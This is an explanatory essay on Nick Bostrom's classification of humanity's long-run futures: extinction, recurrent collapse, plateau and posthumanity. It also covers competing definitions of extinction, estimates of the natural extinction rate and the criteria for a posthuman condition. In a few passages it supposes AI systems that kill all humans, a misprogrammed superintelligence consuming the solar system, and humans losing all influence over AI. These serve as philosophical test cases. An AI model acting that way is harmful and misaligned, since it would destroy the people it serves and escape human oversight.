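# Extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity as long-run futures for humanity

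## The four families of long-run futures

Philosophy and futures studies both examine the long-run future of humanity, meaning what will become of the human species, and of anything that descends from it, over thousands of years or more. For most of history the subject belonged to theology, and philosophers such as Kant, Hegel and Marx later took it up. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which circulated as a complete draft in 2007, treats it as a matter on which people can hold true or false beliefs. The paper sorts the possibilities into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity.

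Bostrom asks how the fundamental features of human life will change, or stay the same, in the long run. These include whether life from Earth dies out, whether it spreads through the galaxy, whether machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence, and whether the quality of life gets radically better or worse. To keep the question manageable, he tracks only the level of technological development, because he thinks most differences between present lives and those of hunter-gatherers ultimately trace back to technology. He uses the word broadly to mean all the useful know-how that people can pass on, including language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors.

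### The diagram

Bostrom draws the scheme as a graph in which each possible future is a line. The horizontal axis shows time, with the year 2007 marked, and the vertical axis shows technological development. The graph has three bands, which from bottom to top are the prehuman, human and posthuman conditions. The human condition includes all of recorded history. A posthuman condition, as Bostrom uses the term, meets at least one of six criteria, such as a life expectancy above 500 years.

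An extinction line ends. In Bostrom's version, a disaster destroys humanity perhaps a few decades after the present. By extinction he means annihilation, with no meaningful continuation, and he treats humans turning into something else as a separate case.

A recurrent collapse line rises and falls indefinitely within the middle band. Each fall is a global collapse, in which advanced civilization breaks down everywhere but some humans survive, and each rise is a recovery. A few collapses would not put a history in this family, because the cycle has to keep repeating.

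A plateau line levels off within the human band and stays there. Bostrom draws two such lines. One levels off at about the present state of technology, and the other well above it but still below the posthuman boundary.

Posthumanity is the family of lines that cross that boundary. Bostrom again draws two, one that climbs slowly and one that rises almost vertically. The steep line stands for what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the idea that a burst of extremely rapid growth will carry humanity across the boundary.

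A future belongs to the family whose pattern it finally settles into, so it can first pass through episodes typical of another family. Bostrom allows, for instance, for a plateau that begins only after several rounds of collapse and recovery. Technology has accumulated throughout human history, with local exceptions, but all the trajectories share this past, so it cannot show which one humanity is on. Bostrom points out that a believer in cyclical history can accept long stretches of steady growth and still expect each to end in decay.

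Late in the paper, Bostrom redraws the graph on wider scales. The human condition shrinks to a thin strip, and lines that stay inside it forever begin to look peculiar. He warns that the drawing is only schematic, which matters because the thinness of the strip depends on the scale he chose, and there is no unit for "technological development" in general. The graph vividly shows that a civilization would have a lot of room to move into, but whether it would move there depends on how likely it is to leave the strip in any given period, which a drawing cannot establish.

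### Why the distant future may be easier to predict

Predictions about technology and society have a bad record, and some scholars would rather plan without them. Bostrom discusses Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who argued that preparing for the future requires a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions rather than accurate prediction. He replies that all three rely on prediction. For example, people who use the lessons of the past must assume that those lessons will still apply.

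He also denies that predictions must get worse as they reach further ahead. In his example, it may be very hard to say where a traveller is one hour after she sets out, but after five hours one can say with some confidence that she is at her destination.

The example works because many different routes lead to the same place and the traveller stays there once she arrives. If she were a courier with another delivery to make, the five-hour forecast might be no better than the one-hour forecast. The forecaster also has to know where she is going, and here the comparison with humanity is weaker, because nobody knows where humanity will end up. But one can try to list the few possible outcomes and ask which of them a civilization would stay in. This is enough for Bostrom, who counts it as a degree of predictability to rule out a single scenario, or to have grounds for calling one set of probabilities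 more reasonable than another.

Three technical terms make the reasoning more exact, and a mug can illustrate them. A state is *absorbing* if nothing that enters it ever leaves. Ignoring repairs, a broken mug stays broken, so "broken" is absorbing. A state is *transient* if whatever is in it will eventually leave for good, even if that takes very long. "Whole" is transient even for a mug that a careful owner keeps intact for a century. "In the cupboard" is also transient, even if the mug goes back there every evening, because one day it will not go back. An *attractor* is a state that many different histories lead into and then stay in. "Broken" is an attractor because slips, knocks, dishwashers and house moves can all lead to it. "At the bottom of a disused well" is not an attractor, because hardly any mug's history leads there, even though a mug would stay there.

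Of the four, extinction is most clearly an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once entered. Plateau and recurrent collapse are permanent by definition, so the dispute is whether any real civilization would stay in either pattern forever. Bostrom leaves open whether a posthuman civilization might fall back into the human condition.

Writers on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, use similar terms a little more loosely. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses the term "persistent states", where an earlier version used "attractor states". The forum essay *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* describes these as states in which things tend to remain for a very long time, if not forever, once they have entered them. This description omits the idea that many routes lead into such a state. The essay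 then draws a practical conclusion close to Bostrom's, that someone who wants to affect the distant future does not have to forecast its events and can instead try to steer towards or away from a state that will persist.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In his Technological Completion Conjecture, Bostrom proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, as long as development continues, the capabilities people end up with do not depend on which projects happened to win funding along the way.

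Bostrom reasons that neglecting a capability only delays it. If nobody funds the direct route, researchers may still reach it indirectly, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where we pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the box eventually fills if we keep pouring.

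Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that researchers would never reach it, however long they tried. Or it might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. His image of sand in a box makes the conjecture look safer than it is, because loose sand can spread to every part of an open box, and the image includes neither of these obstacles.

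If all research ended, the conjecture would be true but useless, because its condition would no longer hold. Extinction would end research, and so would a lasting decision by everyone to stop inventing things.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, grants that the conjecture is false in a strict sense. The expansion of the universe limits the resources within reach, and the likely decay of protons limits the time. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting, and he seems right about Bostrom's version, which covers only *important basic* capabilities. Slight variations on a machine don't add any of those. The objection does apply to looser versions, such as the entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the wiki of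 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In that version, people obtain *all* the technological capabilities that physics allows.

Sandberg loosens the strict reading by asking whether an advanced civilization can achieve every significant capability, or could achieve a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. This is easier to believe than Bostrom's version, but it supports fewer conclusions. A civilization that could build something but never wanted to would satisfy Sandberg's test and falsify Bostrom's conjecture.

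The historical evidence supports the conjecture, but only weakly. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before helicopters existed. Sandberg also reviews many attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to biological weapons, and concludes that none was completely effective. But the inventions were picked because they eventually got built, and ideas that came to nothing are easier to forget. The bans are mostly recent, and a few have held up well so far. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg attributes the success of those bans to very low demand. No existing case can show whether low demand can last for tens of thousands of years.

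If the conjecture is true and research continues, the end point is *technological maturity*, meaning capabilities close to the maximum economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. Technology levels off there because little is left to gain. Bostrom counts a level trajectory as a plateau only if it stays below the posthuman boundary. He thinks that physical law permits posthuman forms of life, so a civilization at technological maturity would have the means to reach a posthuman condition. Some summaries omit the boundary. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long-term future*, for example, defines a plateau as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible, which is much closer to maturity.

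Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture is about what people will be able to do, so predicting a posthuman future from it requires a further premise about what they will choose to do.

### Development and value

The vertical axis measures only technology. In the caption to his first figure, Bostrom warns that "up" is not necessarily "better", and he avoids the word "progress" because it suggests that more technology makes things go well. A condition counts as posthuman if it meets any one of his six criteria, one of which is a population above one trillion. If two trillion people lived under a horrible tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, that future would therefore belong to the posthumanity family, along with the most attractive futures anyone has described.

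An *existential catastrophe* is the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. (Bostrom writes "existential disaster" in this paper.) The word "desirable" makes this a value judgement, so the concept does not correspond to any one of the four families. The tyranny over two trillion people is an existential catastrophe even though nobody has gone extinct. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear after producing new intelligent beings who carried on what people had valued, and Bostrom would not count that as a disaster. A global collapse from which people recover is not an existential catastrophe either, however many it kills, because the loss of potential is not permanent.

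Plateaus are harder to classify. A comfortable, just and permanent plateau would be an existential catastrophe to someone who thinks that most of what is worth having lies above the posthuman boundary, but it might be a triumph to someone who thinks that human life at its best is already close to as good as life gets. Bostrom's graph cannot settle that disagreement, and he did not design it to do so.

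### How long a future has to last

Unless the human species lasts forever, it will one day cease to exist, so without a time limit almost every line on the graph would belong to the extinction family and the other three families would have hardly any members. Bostrom avoids this by using a horizon that is very long but not astronomically long, and he suggests one hundred thousand years "for specificity". He also sets aside the question of whether physics ultimately limits how long intelligent life can survive.

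One hundred thousand years is about as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed, by the lower of the paper's two figures (the other is two hundred thousand). It is short by other measures. Greaves and MacAskill note that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted only as long as a typical mammalian species. The Earth could remain habitable for humans for about another billion years, and the last conventional stars will form trillions of years from now.

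Whether a future counts as lasting depends on the time horizon. If civilization had a one-in-a-million chance of escaping a plateau each year, to use an invented figure, the plateau would be transient in the strict sense. Yet it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, and a historian at the end of that period would have good reason to call it permanent. Its chance of lasting ten million years would be about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of lasting the billion years that the Earth may have left would be practically zero.

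People who disagree about whether a plateau or a cycle of collapses could last may therefore agree on every fact but have different time horizons in mind. Bostrom himself uses several horizons. He applies the 100,000-year figure only to extinction. He writes that a worldwide decision to give up some technology would have to hold for tens of thousands of years "and beyond" to produce a plateau, and in the last part of the paper he measures all four families against the lifetime of the universe.

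## What counts as extinction

Bostrom counts a future as extinction only if humans die out, not if they turn into something else. He adds that a transformed species might itself die out later.

He also mentions an estimate that 99.9 per cent of all species that ever existed on Earth are extinct. This is good evidence that species do not last, but much weaker evidence about how often they leave no descendant species, because the figure includes the ancestors of every species now alive.

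### Rival definitions

To tell extinction from transformation, one has to decide what must survive. In the biological sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it will be extinct when its last member dies. In 2013, Bostrom defined humanity much more broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that he is one of the few writers on the subject to offer a definition. Greaves and MacAskill take a position in between, using "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

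The philosopher Émile Torres (2023) names the main kinds of extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. *Final extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* also leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Torres, a critic of longtermism, uses the terms to argue that many people in the AI industry who warn of "extinction" do not mean the loss of our species. The terms are useful even to readers who don't accept that claim. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other wants to replace it with something better.

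### Four test cases

Four imaginary futures bring out the differences. Each cell answers the question "Is this extinction?"

| Definition | All humans die and AI systems carry on | Humans gradually become another species | A few thousand people survive | All humans die and another intelligent species evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final extinction | No | No | No | Yes, unless the new species counts as a successor |
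| End of Earth-originating intelligent life | No, if machines count as life | No | No | Yes, but only for a time |
| End of "humans" in Greaves and MacAskill's sense | Depends on the moral status of the AI systems | No, if moral status stays comparable | No | Yes |
| Bostrom's extinction family | Depends on what counts as "meaningful" continuation | No | No | Yes |

The definitions differ most sharply over whether humanity would be extinct if an AI system killed everyone. Torres argues that the system would be our successor, so the result would be terminal but not final extinction. If the system did nothing except make paperclips, the result would also be normative extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's wide definition. A superintelligence that destroyed our species would be an intelligent being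 that originated on Earth, so "humanity" in this sense would still exist. Torres compares this outcome to genocide rather than omnicide, the killing of everyone.

This reading depends on counting a machine as "life", and Bostrom's earlier work suggests that he did not always do so. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) uses "bangs" for fairly sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. One example is a badly programmed superintelligence that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. The device is intelligent and comes from Earth, so this disaster counts as a bang only if the device is not alive.

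In the 2009 paper, the difficulty is instead deciding what counts as "meaningful", for which Bostrom gives no test. Few people would call the giant calculator a meaningful continuation of humanity, but a society of conscious machines that kept up human science, art and friendship would have a better claim to be one. Some futures in which AI systems outlive us therefore belong to the extinction family and others do not. Telling them apart requires a value judgement, even though the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph measures only technology.

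In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineering produces a new species over one or two generations, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction. If the whole population changed slowly instead, terminal extinction would have no clear date, because each generation would be much like its parents. Bostrom does not count either version as annihilation. Neither version guarantees a posthuman future, since the new species could have no better technology than the old one.

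If only a few thousand people survived, humanity would not be extinct on any of these definitions, but it might soon be. Torres gives a range of 150 to 40,000 for the minimum viable population, below which a species has too little genetic diversity to persist. A few thousand is within that range, so nobody could say with confidence whether the species would last. Whether the survivors could rebuild civilization is a separate question.

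Finneron-Burns considers a more extreme case in which perhaps one man and one woman survive. They can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she doubts that this would comfort anyone who worries about existential risk, and she concludes that humanity seems to be over. Bostrom's 2002 paper uses "crunch" for a broader category of existential catastrophe without extinction, in which human life continues in some form but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.

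Finneron-Burns also considers the idea that humanity consists of abilities and achievements, such as reason, science and art. On that view, a virus that destroyed everyone's ability to reason would end humanity even if billions of people were still alive, and humanity could continue without any humans if other beings had the right abilities. The idea captures much of what people fear losing, but it is less helpful for classifying futures because abilities can fade gradually and people disagree about which ones matter.

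The last case, in which another intelligent species evolves after we are gone, depends on what counts as a successor. On the more natural reading, humanity has undergone final extinction, because that term concerns successors that we leave behind, and we would not have left this species behind in any useful sense. Its history would be separate from ours. Torres does at one point describe a successor more broadly, as anything that comes after us, which would include intelligent descendants of crows fifty million years from now.

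### Whether anything could come back

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, a process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Only Being Extinct could be absorbing, and some definitions make it absorbing automatically. The definition of terminal extinction, for example, includes the word "forever". This is not evidence that humans could never reappear, because if they did, we would have to say that terminal extinction had never happened. Torres also gives a minimal definition that does not require permanence, under which humanity is extinct if members of it existed at one time and none exist at a later time. This definition leaves open whether an extinct humanity could return.

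Evolution might produce intelligent life again. Bostrom dates the start of the Cambrian period, when the evolution of complex life sped up, to about 542 million years ago. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, which would be enough time for a repeat. Nobody knows how likely that is, since humanity is the only known example. The new species would not be *Homo sapiens*, and it would be very unlikely to appear within 100,000 years.

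AI systems that outlived us could in principle grow people from stored genetic information. On the minimal definition, humans would then have gone extinct and returned. On Bostrom's wide definition, there might have been no extinction, because the machines would have been Earth-originating intelligent life throughout. A case that counted as a return from extinction on both definitions would need a device that could re-create people without being intelligent itself.

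Bostrom writes that after extinction "a comeback is impossible". This is true of *Homo sapiens* if nothing remains that could rebuild the species. The claim is too strong for intelligent life on Earth, which might evolve again within a billion years, so extinction is better described as a state with an unknown and perhaps tiny chance of ending. It still differs from a plateau or a cycle of collapses because nobody is left to look for a way out.

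### The natural extinction rate

Researchers cannot measure the rate of human extinction directly, because it has never happened. Adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on might leave some out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by reasoning from how long humanity has survived.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant annual rate of natural extinction, μ, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species with an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the researchers are nearly certain that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, and they have modest confidence that the true rate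 is below that too. If the species is 315,000 years old, as fossils from Morocco suggest, the two limits tighten to about 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000.

Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago gives a much lower limit, 1 in 870,000 with modest confidence. But *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* are extinct, and the record shows only that some branch of the genus survived. This limit therefore applies to the end of the whole lineage, which continues if one species evolves into another.

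All these figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and they are less reassuring over long periods. A constant annual risk of 1 in 87,000 gives a 68 per cent chance of extinction within 100,000 years, and 1 in 870,000 gives about 11 per cent. Our species' record therefore does not rule out a natural extinction within Bostrom's horizon. Other evidence suggests that the true risk is well below the higher bound. The highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, 1.8 per million species-years, would mean about a 16 per cent chance over 100,000 years.

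The obvious worry is survivorship bias, because only a species that has survived can study its own record. If it takes a very long time to produce people who can date fossils, all such people will look back on a long history, however dangerous their world is.

To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to the model, the arrival of "observerhood", meaning the ability to collect and analyse such evidence. In the simplest version, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate. Even if the expected wait is more than 20 billion years, the limits change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that produced scientists would be those that did so early. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, those scientists would usually find about 1,000 years of history behind them, not 200,000.

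Models in which the chance of observers appearing rises over time, or in which they appear only after several steps, give similar results unless they make early observers almost impossible. The method fails if observers take a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years to appear, because then any species able to ask the question must have survived that long. The researchers find this implausible, since biological and cultural change always involves some chance. They also point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing varied, though much less reliably than dated fossils would. The comparison with other mammals is more convincing, because their extinctions have little to do with whether human scientists exist.

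The frequency of known disasters is also consistent with a low extinction rate. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once every 17,000 years, but they need not threaten the species. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

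The method works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the period of survival, so humanity's long survival does not limit the risk from human-made hazards such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which our ancestors did not face. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If *t* is 80 instead of 200,000, the same formula rules out, at the one-in-ten level, only annual risks above about 3 per cent. Human activity can also worsen natural hazards, as when air travel spreads a disease. But a claim that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14.

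Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and they acknowledge that this part of their case is far more speculative.

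### Estimates from before 2010

The 2009 paper collects several earlier estimates of the total risk, all made before current forecasts about AI. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries. He relied partly on the controversial Doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the order of human births is evidence that the species probably does not have a very long future. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of surviving the twenty-first century at 50 per cent at most. The legal scholar Richard Posner called the risk of extinction "significant" but gave no number. Bostrom himself suggested in 2002 that it would be misguided to assign a probability below 25 per cent to an existential disaster.

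These numbers are estimates of different things. Leslie and Rees chose different periods, while Bostrom set no time limit and included disasters that people survive. Leslie's figure is the easiest to compare with the natural rate. Spread evenly over 500 years, it comes to about 1 in 1,400 a year, ten times the highest natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider credible. Most of his figure must therefore come from human-made hazards or from the Doomsday argument.

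Bostrom warned that publication bias might make the danger look greater than it is, because scholars who believe the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. He still found it noteworthy that researchers who had studied the matter in earnest seemed to agree that the risk was serious. But their agreement may reflect the same bias, since people who already expected danger had more reason to study it.

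## What counts as a posthuman condition

Whether a lasting civilization belongs to the plateau family or to posthumanity depends on where the posthuman boundary is. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- a population of more than 1 trillion persons
- a life expectancy above 500 years
- cognitive capacities, in a large fraction of the population, more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum
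- near-complete control of sensory input, for most people and most of the time
- human psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary, and offers the excuse that the rest of the paper is at least equally schematic.

Some of the thresholds are much nearer than others. Bostrom points out that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old could expect to live for about a thousand years. If the yearly risk of dying is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so his figure corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and the 500-year threshold to 1 in 500. A treatment that stopped ageing could make the whole world posthuman if everyone received it, with no advance in any other field.

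The cognitive threshold is harder to reach. If ability followed a bell curve, the most able of 8 billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above the average, and a large fraction of the population would have to be more than eight above it. That is an IQ of roughly 225, which no test can measure. Bostrom does not say which cognitive capacities he means.

He also does not say who must control the sensory input. He presumably means that people would choose what they see, hear and feel, as in a perfect virtual reality. But a government that fed its citizens false sensations all day would also have near-complete control of their sensory input.

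Bostrom describes the posthuman condition as a level of technological or economic development, but oddly, none of the five specific features he lists is a level of technology or wealth. They are effects that technology might have, so the list and his graph can give different results. If chemists discovered a safe drug that abolished misery and nothing else changed, the world would be posthuman according to the list, but its line on the graph would hardly move.

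### Posthuman beings and posthuman conditions

Bostrom uses "posthuman" for the condition of a whole civilization in the 2009 paper, but for individuals in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). In the 2008 paper, he remarks that the word often causes more confusion than clarity. He defines a posthuman there as a being with at least one *posthuman capacity*, meaning a general capacity far beyond what any current human could attain without new technology. He considers three general capacities: healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive; cognition, which ranges from memory and reasoning to the appreciation of music and humour; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

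A posthuman condition and individual posthumans can each exist without the other. A civilization of five trillion ordinary people living in space colonies would be in a posthuman condition, although none of them would be a posthuman. A woman who stayed in perfect health for 300 years would be a posthuman, but her existence would not put the world in a posthuman condition if everyone else died at 80.

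The thresholds also differ. Bostrom observes that some people already stay healthy and productive until they are 70. Jeanne Calment lived to 122, but she had declined a good deal by then. To become posthuman through healthspan, someone would have to remain healthy far beyond 70, and Bostrom imagines a person who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday. If everyone had that kind of health and died at 200, they would all be posthuman by the healthspan standard, but life expectancy would still be 300 years short of the figure on the 2009 list.

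Emotion is the hardest of the three capacities to define, because what people count as an improvement depends on their values. Bostrom describes a posthuman emotional capacity as one "much more excellent" than any current human could achieve unaided. The person in his example can still be upset or angry when there is good reason to be. The 2009 list requires only that suffering be rare. That condition is easier to measure, but a population that felt almost nothing would meet it.

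Bostrom (2003) had earlier described posthumans as beings whose capacities exceed ours so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human". This definition appears in a list of questions and answers about transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits. Under this definition, posthumans could be enhanced biological humans, human minds running on computers, or wholly synthetic AI systems, and ordinary humans might still exist alongside them. People would need radical modifications to their brains and bodies to become posthuman. The 2009 definition instead covers any sufficiently radical change in the human condition, whether or not biological enhancement causes it.

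Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* sets a higher standard. Its posthumans no longer suffer from disease, ageing or inevitable death, so people who aged slowly and died at 900 would not qualify. Its posthumans also have greater physical and mental abilities and more refined emotions.

Technological maturity concerns what a civilization could do, whereas the five specific features concern how its members live. A civilization could pass the 500-year threshold with one good treatment for ageing and still be very far from maturity. Conversely, three billion people could have every feasible capability but choose to live for 80 years, keep their ordinary minds and accept ordinary grief. They would be at the top of Bostrom's graph without having any of the features he names. Their condition could count as posthuman only under the open clause at the end of his list, and only if enormous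 power that nobody uses is itself a profound change.

### Four cases

The table applies the 2009 list to the present world and three imaginary ones. The last row applies the 2008 definition of a posthuman being.

| | Today's world | Ordinary lives lasting 900 years | A static police state that drugs away suffering | Unchanged humans beside trillions of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion persons | No | No | No | Yes, if the AI systems are persons |
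| Life expectancy above 500 years | No | Yes | No | Only if the AI systems are persons and last long enough |
| Many minds far above the human maximum | No | No | No | Only if the AI systems belong to the population and are that capable |
| Near-complete control of sensory input | No | No | No | Only if the AI systems are people and have such control |
| Human suffering rare | No | No | Yes | No |
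| A comparable change | No, measured from today | Already qualifies | Already qualifies | Probably |
| Posthuman condition? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes if the AI systems are persons, and probably even if not |
| Any posthuman beings? | No | Yes, if people stay healthy | No | Possibly the AI systems |

Today's world is far below Bostrom's thresholds for population and life expectancy. Eight billion people is less than one per cent of the required trillion, and world life expectancy was 67 when he wrote, compared with the required 500 years. People with screens control much of what they see and hear for several hours a day, but that is far from near-complete control most of the time.

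The people who live for 900 years have minds and moods like ours. They qualify through lifespan alone, since their population would probably be too small. A population eventually settles at annual births multiplied by life expectancy, which comes to 117 billion at roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year.

This seems like a radical change. A ruler could hold power for eight centuries, and marriage, prison sentences and pensions would all need rethinking. In 2003, Bostrom thought it likely that anyone who stayed healthy and active indefinitely would eventually become posthuman by accumulating memories, skills and intelligence. This assumes that people would keep accumulating these rather than forget them or settle into habits. If they spent most of their 900 years in a nursing home, their condition would still count as posthuman under the 2009 list, but their long lives would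 not make any of them posthuman in the 2008 sense.

The police state resembles the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls Huxley's characters "subhuman rather than posthuman" because their life expectancy is normal and the regime has deliberately stunted their minds. But if suffering is rare among them, the 2009 list implies that they live in a posthuman condition. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about the people and the second is about their circumstances. Still, few readers would guess that a society could be in a posthuman condition when all its members have diminished abilities.

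A society that used a drug to prevent suffering would meet Bostrom's criterion that suffering be rare, even if the drug also removed ambition, curiosity and love. The criterion does not distinguish this society from one in which suffering is rare because people are healthy, secure and fond of one another. A drug that only stopped people from complaining would not meet the criterion, since they would still be suffering.

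### Unchanged humans beside AI systems

In the last case, people live to about 80 and have the usual troubles, while trillions of AI systems do most of the research and run most of the economy. If the AI systems are persons, the world has more than a trillion persons. Meeting that one criterion makes it posthuman, even though the humans suffer as much as before.

Bostrom's wording leaves unclear whether AI systems count. He uses "persons" for the population threshold and "people" for sensory input, but refers only to "human" suffering. A reader could therefore include AI systems in the population but ignore any suffering they experienced.

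Anyone who accepts that AI systems can be persons still has to decide how to count them. If a company runs a million copies of one program, each working on a different task, there might be a million persons, one person or none. A threshold of one trillion persons is not very hard to reach if every running copy counts.

*Uploading* means scanning a human brain in detail and reproducing the mind as software. Bostrom thinks that uploading would almost certainly produce a posthuman condition, for example through its effects on population size, life expectancy and control of sensory input. Copying an upload might take only minutes or hours, so the number of uploads could grow very quickly, and backup copies could protect them from accidents. He adds in a footnote that uploading would have wide-ranging practical consequences even if uploads were not conscious, although whether they were conscious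 would matter for the value of such a future.

He is right about the practical consequences, since a workforce can transform an economy without being conscious. But the population criterion refers to persons, and many philosophers would hesitate to call something a person if it had no experiences. On their view, a trillion unconscious uploads would add nobody to the population. A world of such uploads might still qualify as posthuman, but only through the open clause.

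If the AI systems are not persons, none of the specific criteria applies, and whether the condition is posthuman depends on whether their existence is a comparably large or profound change. It arguably is, because machines would have taken over most work and discovery, which looks at least as important as a tenfold increase in lifespan. One objection is that Bostrom requires a radical change in the *human* condition, and these humans have the same bodies, moods and lifespans as before.

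The first answer is more convincing if the AI systems are part of human life. People who no longer do most of the work or make most of the discoveries are in a very different situation from ours, even if they are biologically no different from us. The answer is less convincing if the machines work on their own problems in a distant orbit and leave human society alone. Civilization as a whole would then have changed enormously while human life had not, and "condition" could refer to either.

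Under the 2003 definition, a single AI system could be a posthuman if its capacities were great enough, whatever happened to humans. But the existence of one posthuman doesn't establish that the world is in a posthuman condition. None of the definitions depends on who is in charge, so the classification would be the same whether humans governed the AI systems or had lost all influence over them.

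### Whether farming or industry already crossed the line

We can test the boundary by applying the same standard to the past. A trillion people would be 125 times a population of 8 billion. Bostrom gives a population of about 5 million for 10,000 years ago, when people were hunter-gatherers. The population has therefore already grown about 1,600-fold, and Bostrom notes that there are at least a thousand times more of us now.

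If a 125-fold increase in population is enough for a new condition, humanity has already entered one. On Bostrom's figures, the population passed 125 times the hunter-gatherer level, or about 625 million, between the year 1, when it was about 200 million, and 1835, when it was a billion. Farming made most of this growth possible. Industry would not count as a new condition by the same test, because the population has grown only about eightfold since 1835.

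Industrialisation has a stronger case for counting as a posthuman condition when measured by wealth. World output grew about 38-fold during the twentieth century, and output per person rose almost tenfold. But Bostrom sets no threshold for wealth, so this growth could count only under the open clause of his definition.

Life expectancy, by contrast, has not risen since the Pleistocene by as large a factor as the posthuman threshold requires. Bostrom estimates that we live perhaps three times longer than our Pleistocene ancestors. The threshold of 500 years is about seven and a half times the 67 years he gives for the world in 2007.

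No comparable measure exists for the change in people's minds. Bostrom writes that language, literacy, science and other developments have transformed human mental life, and that language, agriculture and perhaps the Industrial Revolution significantly changed the human condition. He nevertheless places all of recorded history in a single band.

The boundary could be defended in two coherent ways, but neither gives a reason to measure from the present, apart from our own interest in the matter. One defense is that absolute growth is a better measure than proportional growth. Growth from 5 million to 8 billion added about 8 billion people, whereas growth to a trillion would add another 992 billion. The other is that the thresholds are fixed levels, which Bostrom chose because they are far from life as it is now. But a hunter-gatherer who drew up a similar list 10,000 years ago might have set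 the population threshold at 600 million, and by that standard we would already be living in a posthuman condition.

This kind of relativity is harmless if the question is only whether our descendants will live very differently from us, but it matters more when someone uses history as evidence. If farming counts as a transition of the relevant size, such transitions do happen, and another seems less fanciful. But *Homo sapiens* may have existed for 190,000 years before farming began, nearly twice Bostrom's horizon, and he says that technology developed too slowly for anyone to notice during most of human history. The rise of farming therefore offers some support both to people who expect a transition and to people who think a long wait is normal.

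### What moving the boundary does

The boundary for posthumanity can be set so low that we have nearly crossed it already. The philosopher Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman. Bostrom reports that the futurist FM-2030 regarded prostheses, plastic surgery, in vitro fertilization and a globetrotting lifestyle as signs that someone was "transhuman". Bostrom doubts that these signs mean much, and he thinks the concept is too vague for anyone to say definitely whether we are transhuman already.

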